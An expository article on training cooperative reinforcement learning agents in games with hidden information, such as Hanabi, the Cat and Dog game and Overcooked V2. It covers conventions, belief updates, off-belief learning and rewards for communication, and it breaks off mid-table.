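# Training reinforcement learning agents when an action's value depends on how other agents interpret it

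## Cooperative games with hidden information, and how agents are trained in them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Researchers study it mostly in games. In many of these games, each player knows something the others do not and the rules limit communication, so players must infer what is hidden from one another's moves. A move therefore changes the game and also gives the partner evidence about what the mover knew. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who cannot see the crossing ahead but infers that a pedestrian is on it because the other cars have stopped.

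In a cooperative game with hidden information, the value of a move can depend on how the partner interprets it. An agent therefore needs a real or simulated training partner, and it tends to learn whatever meanings suit that partner. Agents trained only with copies of themselves often play badly with anyone else. Researchers have tried other training partners, including agents that infer from a move only what the rules reveal, large mixed groups of agents, imitations of human players, and players who follow written conventions.

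### Reward, value and training targets

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step it observes something, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks, usually a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode (one complete game, say):

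$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. It is often close to 1, and Bard and colleagues set it to 0.99 for one of their agents.

The action value Q(h, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation h and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew these values could play well by always taking the action with the highest one. In practice it has to estimate them, and it would be slow to wait for the end of every game to find out how each action turned out. Q-learning, one of the two main families of methods, gets round this by bootstrapping: it fills in the part of the return that the agent has not yet seen with the agent's own current estimate. The result is the training target,

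$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h_{t+1}, a'),$$

and the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(h_t, a_t) a little way towards y_t. Suppose an action earns nothing now but leads to a situation whose best action the agent values at 5. With γ = 1 the target is 5, and if the old estimate was 3, the update raises it. Over many games, information about rewards late in the game works its way back to the early moves that led to them.

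In deep Q-learning, a neural network produces the estimates, and training reduces the squared difference between each estimate and its target. The target is also computed using the network, which can make learning unstable. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) uses a common remedy, which is to compute the target with a slightly outdated copy of the network.

Policy-gradient methods, the other family, adjust the policy directly. The agent plays, and the algorithm changes the weights θ of the policy network in the direction

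$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\big(R_t - V(h_t)\big)\right].$$

Here V(h_t) is the return the agent expected in that situation. If an action led to a higher return, the bracket is positive and the action becomes more likely; otherwise it becomes less likely. Methods that learn V alongside the policy are called actor-critic methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular one that keeps each change to the policy small.

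Both families need a lot of play to train. Bard and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent called Rainbow on 100 million turns of a card game, which took about seven days on one graphics processor. Their actor-critic agent trained for 20 billion steps. They estimate that this took 100 years of processor time, though they think that figure is too high.

### One reward, several points of view

The standard model of a cooperative game with hidden information is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of states and a set of agents, each with its own actions and observations. At every step the agents act, and the current state and their joint action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a turn-based game, all agents but one do nothing at each step. All agents receive the same reward, given by a single function R(s, a). No agent can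 gain at a partner's expense, so a bad result always comes from poor play, poor coordination or bad luck.

No agent sees the state itself. What agent i has to go on is its history, the record of everything it has observed and done so far in the episode:

$$h^i_t = (o^i_0, a^i_0, o^i_1, a^i_1, \dots, a^i_{t-1}, o^i_t)$$

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action after each history. The agents' policies together make up the joint policy, whose expected return measures how well the team does. A designer usually controls every agent during training, but during play each agent has only its own history.

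An agent often needs more than its latest observation. A hint from five turns ago may still matter, as may a partner's decision to pass up an obvious move. Many agents therefore use a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the history from one step to the next. Rainbow did not use one, but the game software kept a record of past hints and showed it to the agent at every turn.

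Hidden information makes a game hard only if the game also involves chance. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) takes this point from earlier work by Ellis. If a game always starts the same way and the outcome of every action is predictable, the team can agree on a fixed sequence of moves in advance. Each agent then needs to know only the time step and which player it is. Shuffling a deck or drawing the starting state at random prevents this, so the agents have to respond to what they see.

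A second player also changes the training target. When two players take turns, an agent that acts at step t acts again at step t + 2, and the target that Hu and colleagues write down for ordinary Q-learning in this case is

$$y_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \max_{a} Q(h_{t+2}, a).$$

The reward r_{t+1} comes from the partner's move, and the history h_{t+2} contains whatever the agent saw of that move, so the target can't be computed until some partner has moved. In the simplest scheme, independent Q-learning, each agent treats its partners as part of the environment and learns from whatever they do. Often one network plays all the seats, as in the Hanabi agents of Hu and Bard, so the partner whose move completes the target is a copy of the learner.

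### Cat and Dog

Hu and colleagues devised a very small game to isolate the problem of interpretation. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, later wrote out its rules in full under the name Cat and Dog. A barrier separates two players, Alice and Bob. On Alice's side is an animal, a cat or a dog at random, which only she can see. She has four options:

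- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost
- leave the light off, also at no cost
- remove the barrier, which costs the team 5 and lets Bob see the animal
- leave the game, which pays the team 1 and ends it

If Alice has not left, Bob then either names an animal or leaves. The reward is +10 if he names the right animal, −10 if he names the wrong one, and +0.5 if he leaves. Both players receive the same total.

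| Alice | Bob | Team total |
|---|---|---|
| leaves | has no turn | 1 |
| removes the barrier | names the animal he sees | 5 |
| sets the light on or off | guesses right | 10 |
| sets the light on or off | guesses wrong | −10 |
| sets the light on or off | leaves | 0.5 |

The small payoffs for leaving are there to make leaving better than a blind guess. If Bob learns nothing from the light, a guess earns 0 on average, so he does slightly better to leave for 0.5. If Alice expects him to leave, she does slightly better to leave first and take 1.

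Removing the barrier has a literal meaning because the rules of the game ensure that it shows Bob the animal, whoever Alice is and whatever she intended. Papers in this field call such information grounded. The light has no meaning until the players share a convention, a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal one and works only if both follow it. "On" could mean cat and "off" dog, or the reverse. Neither code carries a penalty, and either earns 10 every time if both players use it. If they use different codes, the team loses 10 every time.

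### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard and colleagues made it a benchmark and released free software for running the game, the Hanabi Learning Environment. They proposed two tasks: learning a good joint policy for a whole team, and playing well with partners an agent has never met.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players, and four cards in larger games. The cards face outwards, so everyone sees every hand except their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25.

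On a turn a player does one of three things.

*Give a hint.* The player names a colour or rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand, for example "your first and third cards are red". At least one card must match. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and nobody can give a hint when no tokens are left.

*Discarding a card* recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement. If both copies of the green 2 end up in the discard pile, the team can't play any higher green card, and its best possible score drops from 25 to 21.

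A player can *play a card*. If the card is the next one in its colour's sequence, it joins that colour's stack, and the team regains a token when it completes a stack. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when the players complete all five stacks, lose their third life, or have each taken one more turn after someone draws the last card.

A two-player Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints, using the eight tokens it starts with, up to 17 usable tokens from discards and four from completed stacks. Bard and colleagues conclude that this is too few to identify fully all 25 cards the team wants to play. Hanabi also has no free signal like Alice's light, since every hint must be true and uses a token. Good players infer some of the missing information from their teammates' choices. Everyone sees every hint, play and discard, and can ask why a teammate chose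 that action over the alternatives.

Some papers use smaller versions of Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues, for example, test language models on a version with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life, where a perfect score is 9.

### Games lost on lives

Under the published rules of Hanabi, a team that loses its third life scores zero, however many cards it has played. Bard and colleagues note that much of the research before 2019 instead counted the cards already on the stacks. Researchers still use both methods. Hu and colleagues score a lost game as zero, while *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), which tests 17 language models, lets the team keep its points.

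Averages under the two scoring rules are not comparable. A team that scores 20 in each of nine games and loses its last life in a tenth after scoring 18 averages 19.8 if those 18 points count and 18.0 if the lost game scores zero. The difference depends on how a team plays. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until two lives were gone and sometimes went on to lose the third, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives. Scoring lost games as zero would therefore lower Gemini's average more than Grok's.

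Results scored under different rules can sometimes still be compared. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) scores lost games as zero and reports a best two-player average of 21.93 for policies that language models wrote as code. It compares this with 17.5 from Ramesh's team, whose agents keep their points when they lose. Keeping the points can only raise an average, so the gap would be at least as wide if both used the same rule. If the agents that kept their points had scored higher, we couldn't tell how much of their lead came from the scoring rule without knowing how many games they had lost on lives.

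### Overcooked V2 and Yokai

Two newer benchmarks test whether methods that do well in Hanabi work elsewhere. Overcooked V2, by Gessler and colleagues, is set in grid kitchens where cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver dishes for a joint reward. Each cook sees only the area nearby. The game draws a recipe at random and shows it on a display that some cooks cannot see. Two of the six main test kitchens have a button that reveals the recipe but reduces the reward, which makes them a longer version of Cat and Dog. In two others, the cooks can work out the recipe only from whether a delivery succeeded, and in the last two they must infer it from a partner's choice of ingredients.

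In the original Overcooked, every player can see the whole game state. Gessler et al. found that agents failed with new partners in this game largely because the partners led them into states they hadn't encountered in training, and much less because their conventions clashed.

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) adapts the card game Yokai for research. Players must sort nine or sixteen face-down cards into clusters of one colour. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then either turns up a hint card or places one on the board. A hint card may show several colours, and a player may place it on a card of a colour it doesn't show, so hints can be false.

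A player may also end the game at the start of a turn. If every cluster is complete, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one face up but unplaced, and 1 for each correct hint, and loses 1 for each wrong hint. If any cluster is incomplete, the team gets none of these points. Most of the points therefore go to teams that stop early, before anyone has looked at all the cards. A player who wants to stop has to judge from the partner's moves whether the cards that player has not seen are in the right place.

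## Why an action has no fixed value until an interpretation is assumed

When Bob sees the light come on in Cat and Dog, he cannot work out the value of guessing "cat" from the rules alone. The guess earns 10 if Alice turns the light on for cats, loses 10 if she turns it on for dogs, and earns 0 on average if she turns it on whatever she sees. Bob's history is the same in all three cases. The cases differ only in Alice's policy, which he cannot observe.

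### The value of a history

Hu and colleagues put the point generally. Let τ stand for the complete record of a game so far, including the hidden state and everything each agent has seen and done. From τ, a joint policy π has a definite value V^π(τ), because the rules and the policy together fix the probability of everything that can happen next. From one agent's history h^i it has none. Many complete records fit the same history, and how probable each one is depends on the policy the players followed up to that point. To get a number, one has to name a policy π₀ for the past as well as a policy π₁ for the future:

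$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h^i) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid h^i, \pi_0)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

The probabilities P(τ | h^i, π₀) are the agent's belief. Self-play assumes that π₀ and π₁ are the same policy, which may be false when the partner is unfamiliar.

A version of this problem appeared earlier in work on planning for Dec-POMDPs, as opposed to learning by trial and error. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012) points out that a value can be assigned only to a joint policy together with a starting state, not to one agent's policy alone.

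The argument has three premises:

1. A partner who acts on private information reveals some of it by acting.
2. What an action reveals depends on the partner's policy, and in particular on what the partner would have done after seeing something else.
3. The partner draws inferences from the agent's actions too, and those inferences affect its later moves and so the team's reward.

An agent that has watched a partner move therefore cannot work out the probabilities of the hidden state without assuming a policy for that partner. It also cannot predict the result of its own move without assuming how the partner will interpret it. These premises do not hold in every game. If all players see the whole state, a partner's moves reveal nothing new about it, although the agent still has to predict what the partner will do next.

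Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, write out the calculation that turns a partner's action into evidence. When partner j takes action a and agent i then observes o, Bayes' rule gives, in slightly simplified notation,

$$b_t(\tau) \propto b_{t-1}(\tau)\;\pi^j(a \mid \tau)\;P(o \mid \tau, a).$$

The first factor in the product is the old belief, the middle one is the partner's policy, and the last comes from the rules of the game. The agent can therefore use the formula only if it knows the partner's policy or assumes one.

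Suppose Alice turns the light on with probability x when she sees a cat and y when she sees a dog. If Bob sees the light on, the probability he assigns to a cat is x/(x + y), and guessing "cat" is worth 20x/(x + y) − 10. With x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the guess is worth 8. Bob should guess rather than leave and receive 0.5 if he is more than 52.5% sure which animal it is.

If x and y are both zero, the formula gives 0/0. For example, if Alice always removes the barrier, she never lights the bulb with the barrier in place, so Bob can't infer from that policy what to believe if he sees a lit bulb there. New partners can easily make moves that the assumed policy would never make. A trained network will still output a value for such a history, but the assumed policy provides no basis for that value.

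### What a signal is worth to Alice

Alice moves first and has no past action to interpret. She has to predict how Bob will interpret hers. Suppose he always guesses after seeing the light, and reads it as she meant it with probability p. Her signal is then worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

Signalling is therefore better than removing the barrier, which is worth 5, only when p exceeds 0.75, and better than leaving, which is worth 1, only when p exceeds 0.55. At p = 0.8, signalling is worth 6 and is her best move. At p = 0.7, it is worth 4, so she does better to remove the barrier. The physical action and the reward table are the same in both cases.

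If Bob sometimes leaves instead of guessing, p must be higher for signalling to be better than the barrier. When he leaves one time in five, p must exceed about 0.81. When he leaves more than about 53% of the time, the barrier is better even if his guesses are always right.

The value of p can be low when partners learned separately. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents on this game by self-play and then mixed the pairs. About half the combinations scored 10 and the rest scored −10, because agents in some runs had learned to use "on" for cat and agents in others had learned to use it for dog. When an Alice from one run plays with a Bob from another, p is roughly one half, so her signal is worth nothing on average. She still signals because p was 1 with the Bob she trained with.

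### Literal meaning and convention

The literal meaning of an action follows from the rules alone, so it does not depend on the partner's policy. Reading actions literally means leaving that policy out of the formula above. The policy also drops out if the partner ignores its private information when choosing actions, because the middle factor is then equal for every τ and cancels.

In Hanabi, a hint can mean more by convention than it does literally. Hu and colleagues give the example of a partner who reveals that a card is green. If the players have agreed to name a card's colour only when it is playable, the hint also means that the card is playable. Before anyone has played a green card, only a green 1 is playable. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so a player who can see no other green cards and plays the hinted card has a 30% chance of success on the literal reading and 100% under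 the convention. A player who assumes the convention with a partner who does not follow it will lose a life seven times in ten.

Conventions can also build on each other. Once both players take a hint as an instruction to play a card, not playing it can signal that something else is more urgent. The choice of signal may also be arbitrary. Muglich and colleagues imagine one team that uses a green hint to mean that the receiver's rightmost card is playable, and another that uses a yellow hint to mean the same thing. Both teams are equally good, but players from different teams cannot coordinate with each other.

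The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of convention in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity R in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if the following conditions hold and everyone knows that they do, knows that everyone knows it, and so on:

- everyone conforms to R
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R
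- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions
- everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided at least all but one do
- there is an incompatible alternative R′ that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided at least all but one followed it

The light code is a convention in this sense. Alice and Bob share a reward, so their preferences agree. If one of them uses "on" for cat, both want the other to do the same, and the reverse code would have worked as well. Naming the animal after the barrier is removed and it can be seen is not a convention, because no other practice would work equally well.

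Lewis's definition requires more mutual knowledge than a trained network is likely to have, and papers on reinforcement learning use the word "convention" more loosely. The philosopher Tyler Burge made a criticism of Lewis that fits this looser usage. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, because they could have learned another with similar effort. An agent that has only played with copies of itself is in much the same position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution is to emerge. That also seems right for Hanabi, where using a hint to mark a playable card is far more obvious than using a green hint to point at the rightmost card.

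*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures how much Hanabi players rely on more than the literal meaning of hints. Each time someone played a card, a program computed the exact probability that the play would fail, given only the hints received and the cards in view. The "convention gap" is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. In 9,017 plays by people on the site hanab.live, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. It was 1.6 points for agents trained to take past actions literally and 21.7 points for the most advanced agents in the same series, which were trained to infer more.

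The gap does not measure skill, since those advanced agents averaged 24.16 points a game and the people averaged 18.52. The human games also came from a platform where a community teaches a system of conventions, so beginners playing at home may well have a smaller gap. Fukushima and Puphal acknowledge that not all of the gap comes from an arbitrary code, because a partner who tends to give hints about playable cards will also produce one. The largest difference between people and agents was in plays that followed a colour hint about some other card, where the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for the most advanced agents.

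### When one reading seems obvious

Players who have never met might still agree on a code if one code stands out. Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) called such an option a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched an unseen partner. Neither choice is better in itself, but 36 of the 42 people in his informal sample said heads. If one reading of Alice's light were as popular as heads and she knew which one, p would be 36/42, or about 0.86. Signalling would then earn about 7.1, more than removing the barrier would.

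A game can have several equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that anything in a shared culture or environment that draws attention to one equilibrium can make players expect it, and then it is rational for each of them to play it. For example, Schelling remarks that ordinary people lost in a circular area may head for its centre to meet, but only a mathematician would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

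Language models run into this difficulty in Cat and Dog. In one game that Hayler and colleagues report, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that "on" usually maps to the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural convention was "on" for dog. A focal point helps only if both players find the same convention obvious, and an agent cannot tell whether they do from how obvious a convention seems to itself. Many training methods rule out focal points by giving the agent arbitrary codes instead of meaningful names for the animals and the light.

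### Reasoning outwards from literal meaning

The rational speech act model, from linguistics, describes how listeners infer more than an utterance's literal meaning without an agreed code. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with an example in which a speaker uses one word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square.

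The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who hears "blue" and gives each blue object a probability of one half. Next comes a speaker who chooses words for their effect on that listener. If words cost nothing and the speaker uses each in proportion to how well it works, then

$$P_S(u \mid s) \propto P_{L_0}(s \mid u),$$

where u is the word, s the intended object and L₀ the literal listener. To pick out the circle, "circle" works every time and "blue" half the time, so the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, and the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/2. Finally, a more sophisticated listener reasons backwards from this speaker. On hearing "blue" it weighs 1/2 against 1/3 and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. A speaker who meant the circle would probably have said so.

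The same steps don't give Alice's light a meaning. The literal listener gives cat and dog a probability of one half each whether the light is on or off, so the speaker has no reason to prefer either setting for either animal. The next listener then learns nothing from the light, and further rounds change nothing. The model needs a literal meaning to start from. *(RSA)^2* (2025) shows that the listener in this model also gives zero probability to any reading that the literal meaning excludes. Hanabi hints, unlike the light, have a literal meaning, so this kind of reasoning is useful there, and Hu and colleagues liken their off-belief learning method to it.

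Not everyone reasons this way, even with ordinary words. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* found that some participants applied an inverse strategy, in which a person would choose a blue circle because it is the only object that is not red. So even a message with a literal meaning does not guarantee p = 1.

### Other reasons an action's value is hard to learn

More games let Alice average out noise in her returns, but games with one Bob don't help her predict which code the next Bob will use. If each new Bob is equally likely to use either code, her average return from signalling across many Bobs settles at 0, even though the signal is worth either 10 or −10 with any one Bob who sticks to his code.

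Hidden information alone does not explain the problem either. A single agent that cannot see the whole state can keep a belief about it, and *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains that this belief can replace the history. The environment's responses to the agent's actions determine the belief, and the agent can learn how the environment responds by acting. When there are several agents, each must also consider what the others have seen and what they believe. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) notes that one can model beliefs about beliefs explicitly to a chosen depth, but that this scales poorly as the beliefs become more complex and the number of agents grows.

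Partners who are still learning create another problem, because experience of how they used to play becomes out of date. Freezing the partner would prevent this, but an Alice who learns with a frozen Bob learns his code and will fail with a Bob who was frozen using the other code.

In Cat and Dog, the reward is exactly what the designer wants, unlike in the many reinforcement learning failures where agents earn a high reward for behaviour that nobody wanted. Both codes earn the maximum reward, so the reward table does not determine which code the next partner will use.

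### Whether a partner is just part of the environment

In independent Q-learning, Alice treats Bob as part of an unknown environment. He takes in a signal and produces a result, much like a slot machine with unknown odds. Reinforcement learning routinely deals with unknown environments, so on this view Alice's problem is not special.

The objection is correct once the distribution of partners is fixed. If 80% of Bobs use "on" for cat and 20% use the reverse, Alice can treat Bob's type as one more hidden part of the state. Each of her actions then has an ordinary expected return, and using the light with the popular code has an expected return of 6. Learning to do well with such a mixture is called training a best response. *ConventionPlay* (2026), for example, trains a best response to a population of partners.

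The 80% figure is an assumption that someone has to make. Alice can learn a slot machine's odds by playing the machine she will face, but she can't learn the habits of future partners by playing with present ones unless the present ones resemble them. The rules don't help, since they are the same whether 80% or 20% of Bobs use a given code. A learning algorithm that works perfectly will find the best reply to the assumed distribution of partners.

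The choice is easy if a company makes both agents and will only ever run them together. Training them as a pair is then right, and the light is worth 10. If the partners will be people and good records of their play exist, the designer can estimate the distribution. The choice is hard when an agent first meets a partner nobody has data on.

Repeated play would also make the problem easier. Suppose Alice plays ten rounds with the same Bob, who always guesses and never changes his code, and she sees the score after each round. She can try a code in the first round, for an expected return of 0, and then use whichever code works, which earns 90 over the other nine rounds, while removing the barrier in all ten would earn 50. This plan also depends on an assumption about Bob, that his code stays fixed. If he is also trying to adapt, both may switch codes after a failure and fail again.

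### What training methods assume

A method can make different assumptions about past and future actions, which changes what an agent learns. K-level reasoning, from behavioural economics, starts with a player who acts at random and trains a best response to it. If Bob chooses at random among his three options, removing the barrier earns about −4.8 and using the light about 0.2, so Alice leaves for 1. Off-belief learning also begins by treating past actions as random, but it assumes sensible play from then on. Bob then learns nothing from the light and leaves when he sees it, but he names the animal correctly if he can see the animal, so Alice's best move is to remove the barrier. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, agents at the first level of each method did what these calculations predict.

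The table lists the assumptions behind each main training method and Alice's best move under them. Other-Play, in the second row, is a form of self-play that randomly relabels the game for one partner. The entries for populations and human players assume that Bob always guesses.

| Training method | Who took the past actions | Who will take the future ones | Alice's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | a copy of the agent | a copy of the agent | use the light, with either code |
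| Other-Play | a copy with randomly changed labels | the same relabelled copy | remove the barrier |
| K-level reasoning, level 1 | a random player | a random player | leave |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | a random player | a copy that also treats past actions as random | remove the barrier |
| Best response to a population | a partner from the population | the same partner | use the light if over 75% share a code, otherwise remove the barrier |
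| Training with imitations of people | an imitation of a human player | the same imitation | use the light if over 75% of people would read it alike, otherwise remove the barrier |
| Training on a written convention | a partner who follows the written rules | the same partner | use the light, with the written code |

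## Rewarding an action for what it conveys

A hint in Hanabi uses an information token and earns no points. Any benefit comes on a later turn, when the partner plays a card. Maximising the shared score is still the right objective, because the best teams must both give useful hints and act on them, but the score gives an agent early in training very little guidance about which hints to give. In the two-player training target r_t + r_{t+1} + max Q, r_t is 0 for a hint, and r_{t+1} depends on the choice of hint only if the partner plays differently after different hints. A partner that has not learned to use hints plays much the same after all of them, so the targets for different hints are nearly equal.

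Cat and Dog contains the same trap. Suppose Alice, early in training, turns the light on for 51% of cats and 49% of dogs. When Bob sees it on, guessing "cat" scores 0.2 on average, so he does better to leave for 0.5. Once he always leaves, the score is 0.5 whatever the animal and whatever Alice does with the light, so she gains nothing by moving from 51% to 60%. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as an equilibrium in which the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them. Adding a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, a common way to encourage exploration, makes the problem worse by pushing the speaker back towards random messages. The self-play pairs that Hu's team trained on Cat and Dog did find a code, but in longer games agents often never start using the channel.

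One remedy is to give the agent an immediate extra reward for what its action conveys. This requires a way to measure how much the action conveys.

### Changing what a partner does

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid agents for changing what other agents do. At each step agent k receives αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game, α and β are weights, and c is the influence bonus:

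$$c^k_t = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j_t \mid a^k_t, s^j_t)\;\big\|\;p(a^j_t \mid s^j_t)\,\right]$$

s^j is what agent j can see. The distribution on the left gives j's likely actions after what k actually did. The program computes the one on the right by swapping in other actions k might have taken, computing j's response to each, and averaging the responses. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the actual response departs from that average and is zero when they match. Over many games, the average bonus estimates the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's.

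Jaques and her colleagues tested the bonus in Cleanup and Harvest, two games about gathering apples. Each agent has its own reward and can profit at the group's expense, so the games are not purely cooperative. Groups trained with the bonus collected more in total than groups of ordinary actor-critic agents, and in Harvest the ordinary agents hardly learned at all. In one Cleanup run, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour who saw it move could infer that there was an apple out of view. Its ordinary moves had become a signal, as a discard can be in Hanabi.

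An agent can also influence a partner without helping it, for example by getting in its way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that applying the bonus only to messages on a separate channel avoids the problem, because a listener that learns from the game reward alone will ignore messages that don't help it. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the messages on influence alone (α = 0). Across 100 training conditions, agents more influenced by messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

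The argument depends on the listener having had time to learn which messages are worth heeding. The paper notes that honest signalling may not be guaranteed in one-off encounters. In a third version, each agent computes its own bonus from a learned model that predicts the other agents' actions. The agent then doesn't need access to the others' networks, but its model still predicts only the agents it trained with.

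*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bases its influence reward on how an agent affects a partner's next state instead of the partner's next action. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains several agents to focus their influence on the same key parts of the state.

### Signals that nobody heeds

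An agent can send informative messages that have no effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) define positive signalling as sending messages that depend on what the agent has observed or is about to do, and positive listening as changing behaviour in response to messages. They trained pairs of agents on small matrix games in which the agents could send messages without penalty. In one scenario, the messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent or the game. The signalling was a by-product of the task and the design of the policy network.

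Most measures in use at the time would have counted this as communication, because they tested only for signalling. A measure meant to detect listening could also fail. Suppose one agent truthfully announces its move and the other always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change at random from game to game, each reply is best half the time, so across games the replies show no correlation with the announcements, even though the listener uses every announcement. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message while holding the situation fixed and measuring how much the receiver's action shifts. This is close to using the influence bonus as a test.

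Eccles's team turned the two ideas into training losses, which are quantities that training tries to make small. The speaker's loss is

$$L_{ps} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\bar{\pi}_M) - \big(\mathcal{H}(m \mid x) - \mathcal{H}_{target}\big)^2\right].$$

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the messages are. The first term rewards variety across all situations taken together. The squared term holds the unpredictability within any one situation x near a target, typically half the maximum. A speaker with a low loss thus sends different messages in different situations. (Simply maximising the mutual information between message and situation gave poor results.) The listener's loss is

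$$L_{pl} = -\sum_a \left|\,\pi(a \mid x) - \bar{\pi}(a \mid x')\,\right|,$$

where x′ is the listener's history with the messages blanked out. The loss falls as messages make more difference to what the listener does.

In the first test, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 messages to the listener. The listener sees another digit and must name the sum of the two. Without communication, the listener is right one time in ten. In the second test, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search for a long time to find it. Eccles and his co-authors ran each setting 50 times and counted a run as good if it clearly beat play without communication.

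| Added to the task reward | Good runs, digit sums | Good runs, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 28% |
| positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| both | 100% | 94% |

Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, as Jaques had. None of the 50 runs on the digit task was good, and there was no significant gain in Treasure Hunt. Their explanation is that the messages that most influence a given listener do not depend on the digit the speaker saw, so the bonus does not encourage the speaker to send different messages for different digits. These results do not necessarily contradict those in Cleanup and Harvest, which are very different games, but they show that rewarding influence alone does not reliably start communication.

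The paper warns that most policies that minimise these losses earn little reward, because most facts about the speaker's situation are useless to the listener and most ways of reacting to a message are harmful. The losses are meant to get agents to start using the channel, and the task reward then has to make their communication useful. In Treasure Hunt, it often succeeded only partly. In a typical run, the speaker reported on one tunnel and left its partner to search the other three.

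The losses also don't determine which code the agents learn. With 20 messages for ten digits, there are about 670 billion ways to give each digit its own message, and all solve the task equally well. Two pairs of agents trained separately would almost certainly learn different codes.

### Finding a place to talk

Sometimes agents must first discover where a message can get through. In the phone booth maze of Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a sender knows which of two exits is correct, and a receiver in another room has to take it. They can communicate only from working phone booths. The sender must walk to a booth and send a message that the receiver then learns to interpret, and no reward arrives until the receiver leaves. The added reward is

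$$R' = R + \beta\, I(A^1; O^2),$$

where I is the mutual information between the sender's action and what the receiver observes next. It is high wherever the sender's choice can change what the receiver sees or hears.

This reward leads the sender to the booth but doesn't encourage it to send a message once there. For a given policy, the reward depends on all the actions available in a state rather than the one taken, so the sender gets as much for standing silently in the booth as for sending a message. Lo and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that favours using the channel. They also split training into two stages. While the agents look for the booth, off-belief learning keeps them from attaching meanings to the messages. A different algorithm then trains them to agree on meanings. The combined method outperformed existing algorithms on these tasks. Such a reward would be of little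 use in Hanabi, where everyone sees every move and agents have little need to search for a channel.

### Influence without understanding

Cat and Dog shows that influence, signalling and success don't always occur together. The table shows, in bits, how much Alice's choice influences Bob's and how much information her choice carries about the animal. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

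| Alice | Bob | Influence | Information about the animal | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light on for cat, off for dog | takes "on" to mean cat | 1 | 1 | 10 |
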